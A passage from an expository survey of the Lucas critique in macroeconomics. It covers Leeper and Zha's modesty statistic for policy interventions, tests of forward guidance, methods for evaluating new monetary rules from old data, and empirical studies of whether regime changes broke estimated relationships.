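| Shocks of 2/3 for 48 months | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
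| Shocks of 8 for 4 months | 5.55 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The 48 shocks of 2/3 are a clear case of Lucas's problem. A model that holds beliefs fixed predicts that output will be about 4 percent higher after four years. But firms have come to expect rapid money growth and have raised their prices, which lowers output by nearly 4 percent, so the true effect is close to zero. The prediction is wrong even though the adviser estimated the model correctly and proposed nothing dramatic in any single month.

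The four shocks of 8 cause far less lasting error in the forecast. People change their minds faster and more completely than in the other case, but they change them back before firms have adjusted many prices. Leeper and Zha concluded that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to make a linear model inaccurate than a large, brief one, and that many economists had assumed the opposite.

This holds for forecasts two years ahead or more. During the months when people believe in Regime 2, the expectations-formation effect on prices is about as large as the direct effect, so the adviser's short-run forecast is badly wrong. Lucas had warned that an adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead will miss damage that builds up slowly, but with a large, brief intervention the damage comes at the start.

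Persistent interventions are also safe if they are small enough. Halving the shocks from 2/3 to 1/3 shrinks the expectations-formation effect on output from −3.50 to −0.63, because the evidence for Regime 2 accumulates much more slowly.

How long people expect Regime 2 to last also matters. If it usually ends after a year, four years of fast money growth look less like Regime 2, and belief in Regime 1 falls only to 38 percent. Firms that suspect Regime 2 also have less reason to raise prices in advance. Leeper and Zha describe the resulting effect on output as small, but at −1.20 it cancels about a third of the direct effect, and most advisers would want to know about an error that large.

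For the closer pair of regimes, Leeper and Zha fitted the two rules to US data on M2, a broad measure of the money supply. They used the years 1972 to 1982 for Regime 2 and most of the rest of the period from 1959 to 2000 for Regime 1:

Regime 1: g(t) = 0.0013 + 0.75g(t−1) + 0.0019e(t)

Regime 2: g(t) = 0.003 + 0.60g(t−1) + 0.0024e(t)

Average money growth is 6.4 percent a year under Regime 1 and 9.4 percent under Regime 2. In this version the 48 shocks of 2/3 raise prices by 19 percent and output by 4 percent, yet people do not change their minds at all. Money growth is less persistent under Regime 2, so people would not expect a long run of fast growth under it. Shocks are also larger under Regime 2, which makes any particular growth rate less likely. The first shock lowers the odds of Regime 2 by about 2 percent.

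Leeper and Zha took this as evidence that a policy can have large direct effects without changing beliefs. The result depends heavily on there being only two regimes. With these shocks, money growth settles at about 13 percent a year, well above the average of either regime. A real public would surely wonder whether policymakers had adopted some third rule, but the people in the model cannot consider that possibility. Leeper and Zha acknowledge in a footnote about the four large shocks that beliefs would move to a third regime if one fitted the intervention.

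### Four years at 8.20 percent

Leeper and Zha then applied the statistic to Federal Reserve policy. They estimated a VAR on monthly data from January 1959 to September 1998. Its six variables were real GDP, consumer prices, unemployment, M2, commodity prices and the federal funds rate, which is the overnight interest rate that the Fed steers.

Leeper and Zha used assumptions about timing to separate the Fed's shocks from its usual reactions. They assumed that the Fed can respond to the money supply and commodity prices within a month, but does not yet know that month's GDP, consumer prices or unemployment. They also assumed that those three do not respond to financial markets until the following month. In the estimated model, an unexpected tightening reduces output after a short delay and prices after about a year.

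Leeper and Zha illustrate an immodest policy by asking what would happen if the Fed kept the federal funds rate at its September 1990 level of 8.20 percent for four years. Central banks often based their forecasts on an unchanged interest rate. The Bank of England, for instance, published projections more than two years ahead on that assumption.

The statistic is −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment, so this policy is far outside historical experience. The Fed normally cuts rates when the economy weakens. Holding the rate steady weakens the economy further, which would normally lead to an even larger cut, so the Fed has to depart further and further from its usual behaviour. The shocks average one and a half standard deviations in the third year and more than two in the fourth. People would have realised long before then that the Fed had changed its rule, and the VAR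 could not be used to predict how they would respond.

The other example from that autumn is much closer to a real decision. At the Fed policy committee's meeting on 2 October 1990, one member wanted to cut rates immediately, three objected to leaning towards a cut, and some policymakers were worried about inflation. Leeper and Zha compared the actual path of rates, which fell to 6.91 percent by January 1991, with a tighter path that rises to 8.70 percent in October and stays at 8.95 percent from November to January.

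The tighter path requires shocks of 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9. After four years its statistic is −0.69 for output, −1.49 for prices and 0.04 for unemployment, so it is modest. It still substantially raises the probability that GDP falls in 1991, from 0.27 to 0.53, and the probability that inflation stays below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993, from 0.36 to 0.57. The chance of avoiding both a recession and higher inflation is about one in four on either path. A committee could use these numbers, which supports Sims's claim that past relationships can inform routine decisions.

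Leeper and Zha report the statistic only for the four-year horizon, but the first shock alone was more than two standard deviations. The rough formula used earlier, which divides the sum of the shocks by the square root of the number of months, would give the tighter path a value of about 0.9 over four years but 2.4 over six months. An adviser who cared mainly about early 1991 should therefore have trusted the forecast less.

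The statistic covers only the risk that a forecast fails because people change their minds about the regime, so a forecast with a modest score can still be inaccurate for other reasons. On the path that rates actually took, the VAR gave a substantial probability that inflation would rise above 5.5 or 6 percent, but inflation fell to 3 percent by 1992. The projections of output and unemployment for the tighter path came very close to what happened, even though the Fed had not tightened. Many other shocks hit the economy in those years, so these results neither confirm nor refute the test.

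In early 1994 the Fed raised rates by about one percentage point in four months. Most of the increase was the Fed's usual response to the economy, although it looks like a larger intervention than the tighter path of 1990. The shocks were only 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.1, and the statistic was −0.28 for output and −0.53 for prices. Leeper and Zha assessed policy again in April, with three more months of data, and found that continuing to raise rates until August was equally modest.

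### Missed warnings and false alarms

If the adviser calculates the statistic afresh at each decision, a central bank could carry out 48 months of small shocks as twelve four-month interventions, each of which would look modest on its own. The statistic does not detect this unless the adviser also looks back at earlier interventions.

Leeper and Zha examined this danger in the 2002 working-paper version of their article. In their example, people already believe in Regime 2, perhaps after years of unusual shocks, but the adviser thinks they still believe in Regime 1. The adviser proposes shocks of only 0.2 for 48 months. The statistic is 1.30 for prices and 1.04 for output, so the intervention looks modest. But as people see such low money growth, they gradually come to believe that Regime 1 is back, and the expectations-formation effect on output reaches −2.01. The effect would have been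 almost seven times smaller if people had been sure of Regime 1 from the start. The problem nearly disappears when the two regimes are similar.

An adviser can check for it by calculating the statistic for past policy shocks. Leeper and Zha did this for the four years up to January 1994 and got −1.96 for output, −1.76 for prices and 1.94 for unemployment. In the working paper they wrote that this "raises a warning flag", since people might have started to believe in a new, tighter regime. They still judged their 1994 forecasts reliable, because the high values came from a few large shocks rather than a steady run in one direction, and the estimated effects of policy had barely changed between 1990 and 1994.

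These are sensible reasons, but Leeper and Zha are less open about the matter in the published 2003 article. They say in a footnote that the same check "provides no warning signal", which is hard to reconcile with their own definition of values close to 2 as a warning.

False alarms are more common in their simulations. When the regimes were close together, the 48 shocks of 2/3 had statistics of 4.54 and 3.32 but barely affected beliefs. The four shocks of 8 had a higher statistic for prices than the 48 small ones, although they distorted the price forecast far less. Leeper and Zha therefore call a high statistic a necessary but not a sufficient condition for trouble. But a high statistic is not necessary if people firmly believe in a different regime from the one the adviser has in mind, as in the working paper's example.

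The test also needs a history of varied policy, because the denominator of Z comes from the effects of past shocks. An adviser cannot calculate it for an instrument that policymakers have never used, or have always used in exactly the same way. The adviser also has to pick a period with only one regime, because including two tends to make past shocks look larger than they were, and almost any intervention will then seem modest.

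Finally, the test covers actions but not announcements, which can change beliefs before they have any direct effect if they are credible. Leeper and Zha's interventions are surprises, and Laseen and Svensson (2009) contrast them with interest rate plans that a central bank publishes and the public believes.

### Later versions of the statistic

The original statistic is calculated separately for each variable, so it can miss an unusual combination of movements. Suppose policy shocks usually move output and inflation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8. An intervention that raises output by 1.5 standard deviations and lowers inflation by 1.5 looks modest for each variable, but people would hardly ever have seen the two move so far in opposite directions.

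Adolfson, Laséen and colleagues (2005), in *Are Constant Interest Rate Forecasts Modest Interventions?*, used a statistic that considers all the variables together. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, gives the formula:

M = d′Ω⁻¹d

d is the list of changes that the intervention makes to the forecasts, and Ω describes how much these forecasts usually vary and how closely they move together. The adviser compares M with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With two variables, M exceeds 5.99 only one time in twenty. In the example above M is 22.5, which is far beyond that limit. If output and inflation had both risen by 1.5 standard deviations, M would have been only 2.5.

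Adolfson and colleagues applied both kinds of statistic to euro-area forecasts that assume a constant interest rate, using a model that derives the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms. The two-year forecasts were implausible by the joint statistic from late 1998 to the end of 2002. This agrees with Leeper and Zha's finding that holding the interest rate constant can be a drastic policy.

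The results for single variables depended on which shocks went into the denominator. With only monetary policy shocks included, the two-year forecasts were immodest. When Adolfson and colleagues added other shocks to the economy, the interventions became more modest, at least one year ahead. Either choice is defensible, because people who follow the central bank closely may recognise a policy shock, while those who notice only inflation and unemployment can easily mistake it for something else.

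A joint test is not always stricter. Christoffel, Coenen and Warne (2007), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Forecasting with the New Area-Wide Model*, studied forecasts from a European Central Bank model. They imposed assumed paths for interest rates, exchange rates, government finances and foreign economies all at once. These assumptions were modest as long as the test accounted for the joint uncertainty of the shocks.

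All these versions leave much to the adviser's judgement. Harrison points out that someone still has to choose the variables, the horizon and the level of improbability that counts as immodest. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016) add that both the single and the joint statistic assume a normal distribution, which they think is a weakness. If large shocks are more common than this distribution implies, values above 2 are less unusual than they seem.

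Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, generalised the idea to scenarios that involve several kinds of shock, such as a recession combined with a change in interest rates. They measure how far the whole distribution of shocks in a scenario differs from the usual one, and translate the answer into the bias of a coin. A fair coin, which lands heads half the time, means that the scenario is entirely ordinary. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time means that it is very unlikely. If a scenario changes only the average size of the shocks and not their spread, the probability of heads is

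q = ½[1 + √(1 − exp(−v))]

where v is the average of the squared shocks.

In Leeper and Zha's main simulations, 48 shocks of 2/3 have a v of 0.44, and the formula gives a q of 80 percent. Four shocks of 8 followed by 44 months of no shocks have a v of 5.33 and a q of 99.9 percent. The brief intervention is therefore much less plausible by this measure, although the persistent one does far more damage to a four-year forecast. The measure averages the squared shocks, so it ignores their signs and order. Shocks that alternated between 2/3 and −2/3 would also get 80 percent, but they would give people no reason to believe in Regime 2. An adviser who uses this measure still has to check whether the shocks keep pushing in the same direction.

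## Announced, temporary and entirely new policies

Every version of the modesty statistic compares a policy with past surprises. But governments often announce a policy months ahead or say when it will end, and sometimes they adopt one they have never tried.

### Three meanings of "anticipated"

People can anticipate a policy in three senses. They may be familiar with that kind of policy, as when they have seen many surprise quarter-point rate changes from their central bank and expect more, although they can't say when. The government may have announced the policy and its date, as with a sales tax increase set for 1 July. Or the policy may follow a rule that people understand. If the law extends unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passes 8 percent, workers can see an extension coming without any announcement.

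Leeper and Zha's argument applies only to surprise changes in a familiar kind of policy. When a sales tax rise is announced for July, shoppers buy their fridges in June, and a relationship estimated from surprise tax changes doesn't include that rush. A benefit extension that follows a known rule involves no shock. Its effects are already part of the estimated relationships, but only while the rule stays in place.

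Plenty of notice therefore does not make a policy modest. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, treat surprising the public every period and announcing a whole policy path at the start as separate problems. Like earlier authors, they consider the surprise method sensible only for modest interventions over short horizons.

### Lucas's investment tax credit

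An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such measures affect investment, and Lucas considered their work an example of conditional forecasting at its best. But their method treated every tax change as permanent. A government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they invest now instead of later.

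In Lucas's model, a firm's demand for equipment depends on what it costs to use a machine for one year:

cost = (1 + r)(1 − credit now) − (1 − δ)(1 − expected credit next year)

Here r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and the price of a machine is 1. The firm pays the machine's price minus the credit and bears a year's cost of capital. At the end of the year it still has most of the machine left, which is worth less if buyers can get a credit on new machines.

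Lucas used a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation. The table applies his formula to a $1,000 machine and an illustrative 10 percent credit.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected credit that will last forever | $290 | $261 | $29 |
| An unexpected credit that will last one year | $290 | $176 | $114 |
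| A credit that is on for one year and off for five on average | $307 | $176 | $131 |
| A credit that is on every other year | $375 | $176 | $199 |

Investment in the model responds in proportion to these differences. Switching on a credit that comes and goes every other year therefore changes investment about 7 times as much as introducing one that firms think is permanent. For the more realistic credit that is on for one year and off for five, the ratio is about 4.5.

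Firms can choose when to buy, so a temporary investment credit gives them a reason to buy sooner. A firm that buys during a one-year credit pays $900 for a machine and still has 85 percent of it a year later, when new machines cost $1,000 again. If the credit is permanent, new machines will still cost $900 next year, so the firm has no reason to hurry.

The figure of 7 also reflects the opposite effect, in which firms that expect a credit next year put off buying this year. This makes investment unusually low before the credit starts, so the jump when it starts is unusually large. Without this delay, a one-year credit would have about 4 times the effect of a permanent one. Lucas pointed out that his calculation compares years with and without the credit under an established on-off policy. It does not measure the effect of introducing that policy.

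A temporary investment credit mostly moves purchases forward from later years. Suppose an industry normally has 100 machines and buys 15 a year to replace those that wear out. An unexpected one-year credit makes it want 110, so it buys 25. The next year it wants 100 again and still has 93.5, so it buys only 6.5. The credit raised purchases by 10 in the first year and lowered them by 8.5 in the second. A forecaster who assumes that the credit is permanent will underestimate the initial boom and miss the slump. AI developers might shift their work in a similar way, by rushing to train models before a pause or catching up after one.

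The exact ratios depend on Lucas's assumption that firms reach their desired stock of machines within a year. He acknowledged that a more realistic delay would probably reduce the 4.5 somewhat. The direction of the error is much more certain, because any buyer who can wait has a reason to buy while the price is low.

Past relationships can still be useful in this example. If a credit has come and gone in the same way for decades, a simple comparison of investment in years with and without it will correctly show the large effect. Lucas agreed that economists could assess such tax rules well if the rules were stable and firms understood them. Forecasters go wrong when they apply an estimate from lasting tax changes to a brief one.

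### Sudden changes and new policies

Lucas used an income tax surcharge that the government calls temporary as an example of a policy that changes behaviour suddenly, whereas Sims would expect behaviour to change gradually.

The household from Lucas's income example shows how large the jump can be. With the same made-up numbers, suppose it must pay a $1,000 surcharge for one year. Its permanent income falls by only $50, so it cuts spending by $45. The old equation treats the surcharge like any other fall in income and predicts a cut of $387. The forecast is wrong in the first year because the household knew from the law when the surcharge would end and didn't need time to learn.

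This household responds less when it knows a policy is temporary, because it wants to keep its spending steady. The same knowledge made the firms respond more, because they wanted to buy while equipment was cheap. An adviser therefore can't correct a forecast by reducing the predicted response to every temporary policy by the same proportion.

In both cases people know how long the policy will last, but they often don't when a policy is new. Lucas wrote that to assess the credit the US government introduced in 1962, an economist would have to work out what rule firms thought lay behind it. He said this was "made difficult, or perhaps impossible, by the novelty of the policy".

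In the table, a new 10 percent credit lowers the yearly cost of a machine by $29 if firms think it is permanent, and by $114 if they think it will last a year. Even an economist who knew exactly how firms respond to costs could therefore be wrong by a factor of four. Past investment data would not be enough to fix this, but a survey of how long firms expected the credit to last could narrow the range a good deal, so "perhaps impossible" may be too pessimistic.

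### Central banks that announce future interest rates

Forward guidance means telling the public about likely future interest rates. Central banks used it more after the 2008 financial crisis, when many had cut their rates almost as far as they could.

Economists usually simulate an announced, temporary change in interest rates by assuming that everyone believes the announcement and expects the central bank to return to its normal rule afterwards. The results can be absurd, a problem known as the forward guidance puzzle. Harrison cites a standard model in which lowering the interest rate by 4 percentage points for two years immediately raises annualised inflation by around 50 percent. In some larger models, a promise of lower rates can even make output and inflation fall.

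The huge effects come from a feedback loop. When people expect inflation to rise while interest rates stay low, borrowing looks very cheap in real terms, so they spend more. That spending produces the inflation they expected.

Harrison suspected that these forecasts were unreliable partly because such large promises could make people think the central bank had changed its rule. To check this, he extended the joint version of the modesty statistic to cover news about future interest rates. He estimated a model of the US economy on data from 1984 to 2008 and used bond yields to help measure what people had learned about rates up to three years ahead.

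Harrison then simulated promises to hold the federal funds rate at 0.125 percent from the start of 2009. For comparison, he also simulated a much smaller promise to keep the rate a quarter point below the model's forecast for a year. The table gives the probability that ordinary policy news would have at least as unusual an effect on growth and inflation in the quarter of the announcement.

| Promise | News only about the promised period | News about later rates as well |
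|---|---|---|
| A quarter point lower for one year | 73% | 74% |
| 0.125 percent for one year | 0.08% | 3.7% |
| 0.125 percent for two years | Practically 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.125 percent for three years | Practically 0 | Not applicable |

The quarter-point promise is clearly modest. None of the others is, if the limit is the usual 5 percent.

The two columns differ greatly even though the promised rates are the same. In the simulation behind the left column, the two-year promise raises inflation by about 4 percentage points and GDP by about 6 percent at its peak. In the one behind the right column, inflation rises only slightly and GDP by about 1 percent, because people expect rates to be somewhat higher than usual in the third and fourth years, which offsets much of the stimulus. The promise covers only two years, so the forecaster has to guess what people will assume about rates after that.

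Harrison also searched for versions of each promise that would just pass the test at the 5 percent level. The effects of these versions on growth and inflation looked far more reasonable. But the method achieves this by either letting the rate rise before the promised date or raising it sharply afterwards, so the results are forecasts for announcements other than the ones the adviser wanted to study.

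The test's result also depends on several choices. If the adviser looks at growth and inflation a year after the announcement, some very implausible simulations pass, because most of the effects come at the start and have faded by then. When Harrison estimated the model on data from 1996 onwards, the one-year promise passed too. The three-year promise passed comfortably, with a value of 31 percent, in a version that left out the Fed's habit of changing rates gradually. But that version fitted the data much worse, and it predicted that low rates would reduce growth and inflation for a long time. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a forecast of this kind, though failing it is a good reason for distrust.

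Harrison's work shows that past data can sometimes help predict the effects of announcements. Central banks have influenced expectations about future rates many times, and a forecaster can use those cases to estimate the effects of a small promise, but a large promise in the middle of a financial crisis has few precedents. Harrison accepted that people may sensibly have expected extraordinary measures in 2009, and that his model could not reliably estimate the effects of those measures.

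Some forward guidance only explains the existing rule. When the Bank of England introduced its guidance in August 2013, its deputy governor Charles Bean said the main purpose was to clarify how the Bank responds to the economy, rather than to promise to keep rates low for longer than it would otherwise choose. A clarification can change what people expect even if it does not change what the Bank does, and a forecaster who relies on data from before the guidance may miss this change.

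### Evaluating a new rule with old data

A central bank may want to change its rule permanently, for example by responding twice as strongly to inflation. Lucas's argument implies that it cannot predict the effects from ordinary data generated under the old rule. Martin Beraja gives an example in which two models fit the data equally well under the existing policy but predict different outcomes if the central bank stops responding to output. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) corrects some of the numbers in this example and confirms that the predictions differ.

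McKay and Wolf proved that in many models economists can get around this problem with richer evidence from the old regime. The main condition is that policy affects people's decisions only through the path they expect it to take. For example, someone deciding whether to take out a loan cares what interest rates will be next year, but not whether they result from a rule or a one-off decision, because the repayments are the same either way.

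If this is true, shocks under the old rule have the same effect as a new rule if they make people expect the same path. Lucas's tax credit is a simple example. A surprise credit for this year alone lowers the cost of using a machine by $114. News of a credit next year raises this year's cost by $85, because a machine bought today will be worth less next year. Together they lower this year's cost by $29, the same amount as a permanent credit would. An economist who had measured how investment responds to the surprise and to the news could predict the initial response to a permanent credit without having seen one.

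A rule for interest rates is more complicated, because the rate depends on inflation and inflation depends on the rate. Suppose an oil shock raises inflation for two years. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its rate by 1 point for each point of inflation. It wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by 2 points instead. Suppose also that economists have measured the following effects, in percentage points (the numbers are made up).

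| | Rate this year | Inflation this year | Rate next year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +4.5 | +4.5 | +2 | +2 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| News this year of a rate rise next year | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The news lowers inflation immediately, and the central bank responds under its old rule by lowering this year's rate slightly.

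The economist now looks for a surprise of size a and news of size b that together make the rate equal to twice inflation in both years:

This year: 4.5 + a − 0.5b = 2(4.5 − 0.5a − 0.5b)

Next year: 2 + b = 2(2 − 0.5b)

The second equation gives b = 1, and the first then gives a = 2. Inflation is therefore 3 points this year and 1.5 next year, with rates of 6 and 3.

This answer can be checked because the numbers come from a simple economy. Inflation this year is 8.25, minus 0.5 times this year's rate, minus 0.75 times the rate people expect next year. Inflation next year is 3 minus 0.5 times next year's rate. Setting the rate to twice inflation in these two equations also gives inflation of 3 and 1.5, so the economist found the right answer without knowing the equations or the old rule.

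Sims and Zha had proposed a simpler method in 1995 that uses only surprise rate changes, with a new one each period. In slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wolf writes it as one equation in one unknown for each period. In the example, the equation for this year is

4.5 + a = 2(4.5 − 0.5a)

which gives a = 2.25 and inflation of about 3.4 points instead of 3. The method correctly sets next year's rate at 3 points, but people don't know this in advance. This year they still expect the old rule to apply next year, with a rate of 2 points, so they spend more and inflation is higher. An error of 0.4 points might be tolerable, and Leeper and Zha's argument is essentially that it will be small when the surprises are small. It grows when people care more about future policy or when the new rule is further from the old one.

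### Where the method fails

McKay and Wolf assume that the public understands and believes the new rule from the first day, and so can anticipate policy. Their result does not cover the months or years in which people are still working out what the central bank is doing, which is the situation Leeper and Zha studied.

The condition about expected paths also fails when policymakers know something that the public doesn't. Suppose the central bank has better information about inflation, and people treat a rate rise as a sign that prices are about to go up. If the bank changes its rule, people may interpret the same rate rise differently. They would then respond differently to an identical path of interest rates, and evidence from the old regime would be misleading.

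The method also requires effects to be proportional, so a shock twice as large must have twice the effect, in a recession as much as in a boom. This is often a fair approximation for small changes. McKay and Wolf warn that the method is unlikely to work for policies that alter where the economy settles in the long run, such as a new inflation target. That excludes the best-known case of Lucas's critique, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The method is suited to questions about how strongly policy should respond to temporary disturbances.

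Even where the theory applies, the evidence it requires is scarce. The example needed two kinds of shock because it lasted two periods. To reproduce any possible path over 20 quarters, an economist needs 20 kinds of shock, each with a different effect on the future path of interest rates, but real studies have only a few.

McKay and Wolf used two well-known sets of estimates for the United States. Christina Romer and David Romer's estimates mostly capture short-lived changes in interest rates, while Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's capture more gradual ones. Since two shocks can't satisfy the new rule exactly in every quarter, McKay and Wolf chose the combination that came closest. Under their assumptions, the result correctly predicts the effects of a slightly different policy from the one they wanted to study, and they can measure how different it is.

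They applied this to a disturbance that makes investment less productive, and asked how the economy would respond under several monetary rules. The approximation was good for a version of the Taylor rule and for a policy that targets total spending. It was poor for a policy of holding the interest rate constant, because the rate still fell too far under even the best combination of the two shocks. The approximation worked in the other cases partly because the disturbance faded fairly quickly. A longer-lasting one would have required evidence about interest rates much further in the future.

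Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, proposed using an economic model to fill this gap. The researcher first forecasts the economy from past data and estimates the effects of whatever policy shocks are available. The model then extends those estimates to kinds of policy that the data don't cover. A later version, *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (2026), concluded that existing evidence is enough to evaluate changes in near-term policy, while more persistent changes require a model. Sims and Lucas had argued over roughly the same division, but here it depends on which shocks economists have managed to measure, so a new study of long-lasting shocks could move it.

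An instrument that nobody has used before has no past shocks to combine, so the economist has to rely on theory or on evidence about something that affects people in the same way. Hall and Jorgenson did this for the tax credit by treating it as a fall in the cost of equipment.

### Improving a decision without a full model

Policymakers often want to know whether their current plan could be better, which is a narrower question than what a new rule would do. Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, show that policymakers can answer it with only a forecast of their target variables under the plan and estimates of how policy shocks affect those variables.

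Suppose a central bank wants to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between inflation and unemployment and their targets. It expects inflation to be 1 point too high and unemployment to be on target. Past surprises show that a quarter-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.2 points and raises unemployment by 0.1. With s quarter-point rises, the loss is

(1 − 0.2s)² + (0.1s)²

This is 1 under the current plan and falls to 0.2 at s = 4, so the bank should set its rate one point higher. It reached this conclusion without modeling why people respond as they do.

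The calculation can show more easily that a plan is bad than that it is good. If the bank has evidence about only one kind of shock, it may miss an improvement that another kind would bring. A full-point rise may also be too unusual for past surprises to be a good guide, in which case the bank has found the right direction for the change but perhaps not the right size. Barnichon and Mesters (2026), in *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics*, extend the approach and use it to evaluate the European Central Bank's policy from 1999 to 2023.

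All these methods rely on estimates that may be inaccurate, but policymakers usually treat them as exact. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this approach with one that averages over the plausible effects of policy, and measured how far each fell short of what a policymaker who knew the true effects would achieve. In simulations based on US data, the typical shortfall under the usual approach was almost 8 times as large as under averaging when policy came as a series of surprises, and 3 times as large when policymakers announced a path.

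Kitagawa and Martinalli also worked out what each approach would have recommended to the Federal Reserve at the start of 2006 for the next eight quarters. With surprises, both recommended substantially higher interest rates than the Fed set. But either plan would have required large surprises quarter after quarter, and it is hard to believe that the public would have kept being surprised. With an announced path, and evidence on three kinds of shock, the approach that allows for uncertainty recommended a moderate rise followed by cuts. The usual approach's recommendation differed in shape and sign from the one it had given for surprises.

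## Have changes of regime broken estimated relationships?

Lucas showed that estimated relationships shift when the policy rule changes, but not how far they shift. For a single coefficient, the answer is roughly a product:

shift in the coefficient ≈ sensitivity of the coefficient to the rule × size of the change in the rule

A relationship may hold steady through a change of policy because it is not very sensitive to the policy rule, or because the rule changed little. In the first case, the critique matters little in practice and advisers could use old data even to judge a drastic reform, but in the second, the critique has not yet had a proper test. Rudebusch (2002) drew this distinction in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. The relationship may also have shifted without the statistician noticing.

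Much of the evidence concerns the US Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979, when, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, it began to target bank reserves and let interest rates swing widely. It returned to roughly its old procedures in 1982, but many economists think it has responded more strongly to inflation ever since.

### Relationships that shifted

Some early studies found clear breaks. *The Reaction of Reduced-Form Coefficients to Regime Changes* (1984) tested whether major changes in fiscal, monetary and regulatory policy could explain why an equation for US interest rates had been unstable for years. The coefficients moved with policy, and the shifts were statistically significant and large enough to matter.

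Miller and Roberds (1987), in *The Quantitative Significance of the Lucas Critique*, tested the kind of conditional forecast that Sims and his colleagues recommended. They built a VAR of the US economy and picked two dates when the policy rule had plausibly changed. The coefficients shifted significantly after both dates, and the conditional forecasts got worse. This is direct evidence against Sims's method, at least around those dates.

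However, a VAR can break even if nobody looks ahead, as Hamilton (1991) pointed out in a comment on the published article. Suppose each percentage point on this month's interest rate lowers spending by 0.5 percent, and the central bank sets the rate at 1.5 times last month's inflation. A regression of spending on last month's inflation gives a coefficient of −0.75. If the bank raises the multiple to 2, the coefficient becomes −1, although households respond to interest rates exactly as before. An adviser who models the central bank's rule separately can correct for this kind of break. Lucas was worried about breaks in which the households' response, here 0.5, changes.

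Hamilton also doubted that poor forecasts reveal a break. Random changes in many economic variables accumulate, so forecast errors grow with the forecast horizon. If a variable moves each quarter by a random step with a standard deviation of 1, even a good forecast for four years ahead will typically miss by 4. A policy change that moved the variable by 2 would be very hard to detect.

### Tests of exogeneity

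Other economists looked for relationships that stay constant while policy changes. They call such a relationship super exogenous.

Suppose households hold 2 percent less cash for each percentage point of interest they expect next year. Under the old policy, 90 percent of any rise in the interest rate lasts into the next year. A regression of cash holdings on this year's rate therefore gives a coefficient of −1.8. Under a new policy, only half of any rise lasts, and the coefficient becomes −1. If households instead respond only to this year's rate, the coefficient is −2 under both policies.

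The statistician first estimates how the interest rate behaves and looks for dates when that behaviour changed, then checks whether the equation for people's cash holdings changed at the same dates. If the equation stayed the same when the interest rate's behaviour changed, the statistician concludes that expectations about policy have little effect on how much cash people hold.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and classified each by the evidence it offered. They found "virtually no evidence" supporting the critique. Many studies had found super exogenous relationships, and Ericsson and Irons added their own example, money demand in the United Kingdom. They took these results to refute the critique for those relationships.

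Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked whether the test works by simulating an economy in which the critique certainly applies, because households and firms have rational expectations. Wages are fixed a year in advance, and the central bank adjusts money growth in response to inflation and output. Lindé estimated the central bank's rule separately for the periods when Arthur Burns, Volcker and Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed. Moving from one chairman's rule to another's significantly changed how the simulated economy behaved.

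Lindé then applied the super exogeneity test to the simulated data, using money demand and consumption, the relationships most of the real studies had examined. The test failed far too often to reject the false hypothesis that these relationships had stayed the same. He concluded that it can't detect when the Lucas critique applies in samples of realistic length.

This makes the survey by Ericsson and Irons much weaker evidence, but still some evidence. If the test catches a real break only one time in five, ten independent studies would all miss it about 11 percent of the time, so ten negative results would still count for something. But the studies in the survey were far from independent, since so many examined the same two relationships.

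In a companion paper, *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé fitted a model without explicit expectations, typical of those central banks use, to data from a similar simulated economy. The model's coefficients were considerably unstable, both statistically and economically, when the policy rule changed. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's economy does not reproduce actual business cycles well, and that rules for money growth are hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. These are good reasons to doubt that the breaks in the real economy were as large as Lindé's, but they don't make the test reliable, because it failed to find breaks that were there.

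### How large a break to expect

Rudebusch asked what a statistician would see if Lucas were right about how people behave and US policy had changed by as much as economists believe. He started with a small model in which spending depends partly on what people expect. One of its reduced-form coefficients is the effect of last period's inflation on output:

θ = b(1 − μg) / (1 − 0.95m + bμh)

Here b is the effect of interest rates on spending, which Rudebusch set at 0.1. The weights μ and m, both between 0 and 1, measure how much people's spending depends on the interest rate and the output they expect, respectively. The policy rule affects θ through g, the number of points by which the central bank raises its rate for each point of inflation, and h, its response to each percent of extra output. If people do not look ahead, μ and m are 0 and the rule does not affect θ, which equals b.

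The table applies Rudebusch's formulas to two rules, a weak one (g = 1.1, h = 0.5) and a strong one (g = 2.5, h = 1). Rudebusch considered differences of this size roughly equal to the estimated changes in US policy.

| How far people look ahead | Effect of past output, weak rule | Effect of past output, strong rule | Effect of past inflation, weak rule | Effect of past inflation, strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
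| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| More | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.38 |

Higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people who don't look ahead spend more. People who expect the central bank to respond strongly spend less, because they know that borrowing will soon become more expensive. The coefficient on inflation therefore falls, and can change sign.

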